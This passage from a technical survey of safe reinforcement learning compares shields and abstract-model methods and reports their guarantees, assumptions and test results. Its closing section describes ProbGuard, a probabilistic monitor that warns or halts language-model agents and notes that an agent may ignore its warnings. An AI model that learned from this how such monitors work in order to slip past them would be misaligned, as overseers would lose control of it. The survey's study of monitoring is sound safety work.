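| SOOPER | Average cost per episode | Throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ | A safe fallback policy; limits on how abruptly the environment changes; reliable estimates of uncertainty |
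| ARL, by Mason and colleagues | Probability of reaching the goal, expected reward and other PCTL requirements | After learning | An accurate abstract model that contains everything relevant; an agent that finds the best policy within its restrictions |
| Probabilistic shield, by Jansen and colleagues | Risk of each action compared with the safest one; no limit for the whole run | At each step while the shield is active | Correct probabilities; the safest possible choices afterwards |
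| Budget shield, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) | Probability of failure | Throughout | Exact probabilities for everything relevant to safety |
| Robust shield, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | Probability of failure | Throughout; if the ranges come from data, only with the confidence of those ranges | True probabilities within the ranges; merged states with the same labels, actions and ranges |
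| ASE, by Roderick and colleagues | Any dangerous action during the whole run | Throughout, with probability at least 1 − δ | A safe starting set; correct analogies between actions; a known minimum probability for every possible outcome |
| Shield by Alshiekh and colleagues | Any violation of the safety rule, in every run | Throughout, while the shield is active | An environment that always stays within the limits of the abstraction |

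## What if the coarse model is wrong or has to be learned?

Every guarantee so far depends on the coarse model, and engineers can get that model wrong in several ways.

A probability in the coarse model may be wrong, and even a small error can matter. Suppose ARL's model of the guarded building gives the hidden spot in room E's doorway a risk of 0.07, but the camera catches the agent there 10% of the time. The route that matches policy C crosses this doorway twice, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73 instead of 0.78, which is below the owners' requirement of 0.75.

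The coarse model may be missing a transition. If the floor plan shows a wall where the lobby actually opens onto the stairwell, the model checker calculates zero risk of falling for a robot moving along that wall. Counting outcomes gradually corrects a wrong probability, but it can't reveal a missing transition until that transition occurs.

The coarse model may omit a hazard altogether, such as a loose floor panel in room D. It has no abstract state for falling through the floor, and nobody has labelled that event as one to avoid. More data can't fix this unless a person or sensor identifies the event as harmful.

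### Correcting the model after a failed test

Mason extended ARL with a loop that he calls knowledge revision:

1. Search the abstract model for policies that meet the requirements, and choose one.
2. Let the agent learn under that policy's restrictions.
3. Test the learned policy against the requirements.
4. If it fails, replace the model's probabilities and rewards with observed ones and start again.

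The observations can come from the agent's own missions or from an outside source. The loop ends when a policy passes the test or time runs out.

To allow for missing transitions, the engineer adds connections between rooms that have no known doorway and sets the risk of capture on each to 1. The model checker then rejects any policy that relies on such a connection. If a doorway turns out to exist, the program only has to update that number. Adding a state is harder because it can alter the structure of the whole model. Mason knew of no automatic way to do it, so knowledge revision can't add the loose floor panel.

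In the guarded-building tests, Mason put a doorway between every pair of adjacent areas and allowed any doorway to have a camera. In each of 30 trials, up to four transition probabilities and up to two flag values differed between the model and the building. Of the 26 trials that ended with a safe policy, 16 needed one revision, 7 needed two and 3 needed three. In the other four, the search found no acceptable abstract policies, either because none existed or because they were too rare to find in the time allowed. In the hand-washing task, Mason varied the person's chances of progress and the cost of a prompt at each stage, and one revision was always enough.

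These figures describe the final policies. Until a policy fails the test, the agent acts on the faulty model. In the guarded building, each round of training lasts 100,000 missions, so in the example with room E's camera, the agent would be captured about 5,000 more times per round than the model predicts, even if it uses the hidden spots from the start.

Each revision also means another round of training, so Mason lets the agent reuse some of what it has learned. A program finds moves between rooms that both the old and new abstract policies allow. For every square in the room where such a move starts, it copies the old Q-values into the new table. The agent learns the Q-values for the other squares from scratch.

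| | Guarded building | Hand-washing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to prepare the reused values | 6.9 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Average training run without reuse | 204 seconds | 156 seconds |
| Average training run with reuse | 180 seconds | 141 seconds |

The total saving is modest, but in the guarded building the agent's expected reward at the start of a run was about 50% higher. This helps if the agent has to start working before it finishes learning. The method needs a table of Q-values, so it doesn't work for agents that store their estimates in a neural network.

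### Learning a range for each probability

After each revision, Mason's model checker treats the model's numbers as exact. In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead learn a range for each probability and plan for the worst case within those ranges.

They start with recorded transitions or a simulator. For each state and action, a program counts how often each outcome occurred and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. The permitted chance of error is shared among all the intervals. Suppose the engineer wants 95% confidence that all 1,000 intervals in a model are correct. Each one may then be wrong with probability 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. If a step has never led to a fall, the shield must still allow for the following risk:

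| Tries without a fall | Highest risk in the range |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 41% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% |

A shield built on point estimates would set the risk to zero in every row. If the true risk is 3%, there is a 54% chance of seeing no falls in 20 tries, and the shield would then treat the step as harmless.

The intervals alone can never rule out a transition, because their upper end stays above zero however often the agent tries the step. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two solutions. The engineer can list all the possible transitions in advance or state a minimum probability for every possible outcome. With a minimum of 0.1 and the same share of error, 101 tries that all end on the same square are enough to rule out any other outcome. With a minimum of 0.01, it takes 1,055 such tries.

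The shield uses only the abstract state and its own record of the remaining risk budget, so engineers need to learn only the probabilities that affect safety. In the guarded building, where the flags don't affect the risk of capture, an engineer would need samples for 936 pairs (234 squares × 4 moves) instead of 59,904. At 20,000 samples per pair, that is about 19 million samples instead of 1.2 billion.

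The soundness theorem guarantees that every policy the shield allows breaks the safety rule with probability at most p. It has these conditions:

- There are finitely many abstract states.
- The true probabilities of moving between abstract states lie within the learned ranges.
- Any violation of the rule shows up after a finite number of steps.
- The calculated upper bound on the risk from the starting state, β₀, is no higher than p.

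A second theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. It compares the best policy under the shield with the best policy that is safe under the true probabilities:

lost reward ≤ 2B · [ d / (d + p − β₀) + ηH / (κ + ηH) ]

B is the largest absolute value the total reward can have, so the total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2B. The first fraction reflects rounding in the risk calculation, where d is the largest amount by which the calculated upper bounds exceed the exact worst-case risks. The second reflects the width of the ranges, where η is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any others the ranges allow. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, and κ is how far the worst-case risk of some safe policy lies below p.

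This version of the theorem applies to environments with finitely many states. It requires β₀ to be strictly below p, every choice of probabilities within the ranges to allow the same transitions, and each abstract history to correspond to only one ground history.

The bound shrinks as the ranges narrow, but making it useful takes a lot of data. With η = 0.001, H = 20 and κ = 0.02, the second fraction is 0.5, so the agent could lose half of the largest possible difference in reward. Reducing that fraction to 0.05 requires an η of about 0.00005.

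Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with few or moderate numbers of samples they frequently missed the required safety level. Shields built on ranges met that level whenever the program could build them. With few samples they earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more data, their rewards came close to those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. The safety measurements are rough because each used 15 evaluation episodes, so one failure counts as 6.7%.

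With this method, the agent doesn't have to encounter a hazard, but something else has to collect the data. In the experiments, the samples came from simulating every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The guarantee applies to the environment that produced the samples. If the real stairs are more slippery than the simulated ones, more simulated samples will not reveal the difference.

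### Relearning the shield while the agent trains

Without a simulator or old records, the agent has to gather data in the real environment. Brorholt and colleagues studied this case in 2026. Their agent knows from the start which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. It trains under a shield, and every 1,000 episodes a program updates the probability estimates and computes a new shield.

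A cautious shield blocks the actions that would provide the missing data. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the highest value, 30%, and blocks the action. It would also block an action known to have a 30% risk, so it doesn't distinguish between actions that are known to be too risky and those that only might be. An optimistic shield uses the lowest value, 10%, and allows the action, so the agent can gather data on its risk.

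Brorholt and colleagues used the robust shield except on 5% of the agent's steps, when the agent picks a random action from the full list and the shield doesn't check it. The robot at the edge of the stairwell therefore has a 1.25% chance of falling per visit, or about 72% over 100 visits. When the researchers restricted the random steps to actions that the shield permitted, the agent tended to stop trying new actions once it had one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

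In most of the environments, the agent with the relearned shield had about as many accidents during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. But this caution lowered the reward in an environment called "gravity", where the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5% and earned a reward of 19.86. With the relearned shield, it crashed in about 4% but earned only 8.27.

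The result also depends on how many steps the shield looks ahead:

| Steps ahead | Reward in "gravity" | Episodes with a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at every step. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the risky road and the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes. At 100 steps or more, the shield blocked the risky road and there were no failures.

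More frequent updates don't reliably help. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced crashes in "gravity" to zero, but the reward fell to −2.32. In an environment where the agent has to walk around a predator, the same change raised the failure rate from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74. Each update changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

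Robust shields were not always the safest either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found a mediocre route and collected most of its data there, so the ranges narrowed along that route but stayed wide elsewhere. The shield therefore kept the agent on that route, even though safer ones may have existed. The final policy still failed in 8.3% of episodes.

### Discovering the hazards by running into them

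Brorholt and colleagues' agent knows which states are unsafe, but Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, assume that theirs does not. Their agent treats every state as safe until it has entered that state and received the label "unsafe". It must therefore encounter a hazard at least once to learn of it, and the method can only help it avoid repeating the mistake.

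After a number of episodes, a program builds an abstract MDP from the agent's records by dividing the space into rectangular boxes. Each box is either safe or unsafe, and every unsafe state that the agent has visited must lie in an unsafe box. An unsafe box may also contain safe states, up to a set share (5% in three of the tests and 15% in the other). If the robot has fallen at two neighbouring squares, for example, the box around them may also include a harmless square of the lobby. Errors about places the agent has visited can therefore only make the model too cautious, but the model is still too optimistic about places the agent hasn't visited.

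The program keeps the model small by merging neighbouring boxes that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities. This tends to produce large boxes in safe areas and small ones near known hazards. In one grid world, merging reduced the number of states from 3,200 to 30.

The safety requirement limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state to λ. A statistical test tracks how often the agent fails, and if the rate is probably above λ, training in the real environment pauses. The program then searches the abstract model for counterexamples, which are the smallest possible parts of the model where the probability of reaching an unsafe state still exceeds λ. It can find several different counterexamples by excluding some of the actions it has already used.

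Each counterexample becomes a small practice environment. The agent moves from box to box according to the abstract model, and for each move the program picks a matching real transition from the records. When the agent reaches an unsafe box, it receives a penalty, which lowers the Q-values of the actions that led there. If the records contain no matching transition, perhaps because the box was wrongly labeled unsafe, the program discards that practice run. The agent then returns to the real environment, where the practice guides its choices but doesn't rule out any actions.

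Ji and Filieri compared the method with ordinary Q-learning on two discrete tasks, and with a neural-network version of Q-learning on two continuous ones. The safety rates below are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Required safety rate | Ordinary learner | With counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with two goals | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Slippery frozen lake | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 |
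| Continuous version of the grid | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| Mars rover | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 |

The safety rate rose by an average of 40.3% in relative terms, although the paper's abstract describes this as an average reduction in safety violations. In one task, the safety rate rose from 0.299 to 0.572, or by 91%, while the failure rate fell from 0.701 to 0.428, or by 39%. The average fall in the failure rate over the four tasks was about 29%. All four safety rates are below the required level, although Ji and Filieri report that in the first task the agent's safety rate passed the threshold much sooner than with other methods. Rewards were similar to the ordinary learner's or better, except in the Mars rover task, where they fell from 0.947 to 0.86.

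Ji and Filieri also state that the agent eventually learns a policy that earns the highest reward and meets the safety requirement, if at least one of the highest-reward policies is safe. This guarantee applies to the learned policy and doesn't limit the number of accidents during learning.

### When the model comes from a neural network

Boxes work when a few numbers describe the state, but many agents receive only images. For these agents, a neural network called a world model can learn both the abstract states and how they change. It compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current code and the agent's action.

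Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield on the DreamerV3 world model. People supply only labels that show when the agent has broken a rule. The agent learns everything else, including a fallback policy that tries to avoid violations and ignores reward.

Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures in which the agent takes the action and then follows its usual policy. Each simulation runs for 15 steps, and a separate network estimates the danger from there to step 30. The permitted risk is 10%, but the shield leaves a margin of 9 percentage points for estimation error. It therefore allows the action only if at least 99% of the futures are safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may contain a violation. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

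The researchers proved that such an estimate is accurate to within a margin ε, with a given confidence, if the world model's error per step is small enough in every state. With ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, this error, measured as total variation distance, must be at most 0.09 / 30 = 0.003. Even then, their formula gives a confidence of only about 75% for each check with 512 futures, compared with 99.95% for a perfect model.

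An error of 0.003 is hard to guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli also proved how many tries are enough in environments with finitely many states. If each action in a grid world can lead to only four squares, their formula requires about 11 million tries of each relevant action in a single square for 95% confidence. They have no such number for images. They show that training the world model reduces an upper bound on the error, and they hope the error becomes small enough for the other results to apply.

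They tested the method on five Atari games, with 10 million steps of training and one run per game:

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
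| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by between 21% and 97% in every game and didn't noticeably lower any score. Since each game had only one run, some of these differences may be due to chance. In *Enduro*, two standard algorithms without protection had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

The thousands of remaining violations occur partly because the model can predict a violation only after it has seen labelled examples, so the agent has to break the rules before the shield can enforce them. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training and suggest starting with recorded or expert data. Alshiekh and colleagues' handmade shield for *Seaquest* never let the agent break its two rules about surfacing. The learned shield's task was harder, though, because its rules also forbade being hit.

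### Small models of language-model agents

A coarse model can also describe how an agent usually behaves. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to monitor agents controlled by a language model, such as a household robot that takes instructions in plain English. This monitoring doesn't require knowing how the agent chooses its actions.

An expert writes a list of yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The answers form the abstract state, so n questions give at most 2ⁿ states. The expert also marks which states are unsafe and which transitions are impossible. A program then counts transitions in recordings of the agent at work. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those it turned the stove on next, a probability of 16.85%.

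The program adds 1 to the count of every transition that the expert hasn't ruled out, so that it doesn't treat rare events as impossible. If the agent has left a state ten times and reached only two of its three possible successors, the third gets a probability of 1 / 13, or about 8%. The monitor can therefore warn of a transition that nobody has seen yet, but only between states that the expert's questions distinguish.

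The result is a Markov chain because the agent's behavior determines the probabilities. While the agent works, PRISM calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the language model's prompt, naming the rule at risk and the transition that causes concern. The agent may ignore the warning. The monitor can also stop the agent.

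In tests on household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agent still completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. The strictest version that stops the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. The chain has no separate actions, so the monitor can't list the safe ones as a shield would. The chain also describes how the agent behaved without warnings, and a warning changes that behaviour.

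Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with software that doesn't use a language model. The monitor predicted the violation in all seven scenarios. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned as much as 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in three scenarios it warned less than a second before. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds.

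Wang and colleagues prove that with enough recordings, the calculated probability of staying safe is close to the true one with high confidence. How many recordings this takes depends on how much small errors in the chain are amplified in the final probability. A car stays in the same abstract state for long periods, so tiny errors accumulate, as they did for the robot in the waiting rooms. The paper puts the amplification at 10 million to 100 million for driving, and the number of recordings needed grows with its square. Wang and colleagues used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their driving results, though those results do show that the warnings can be useful.
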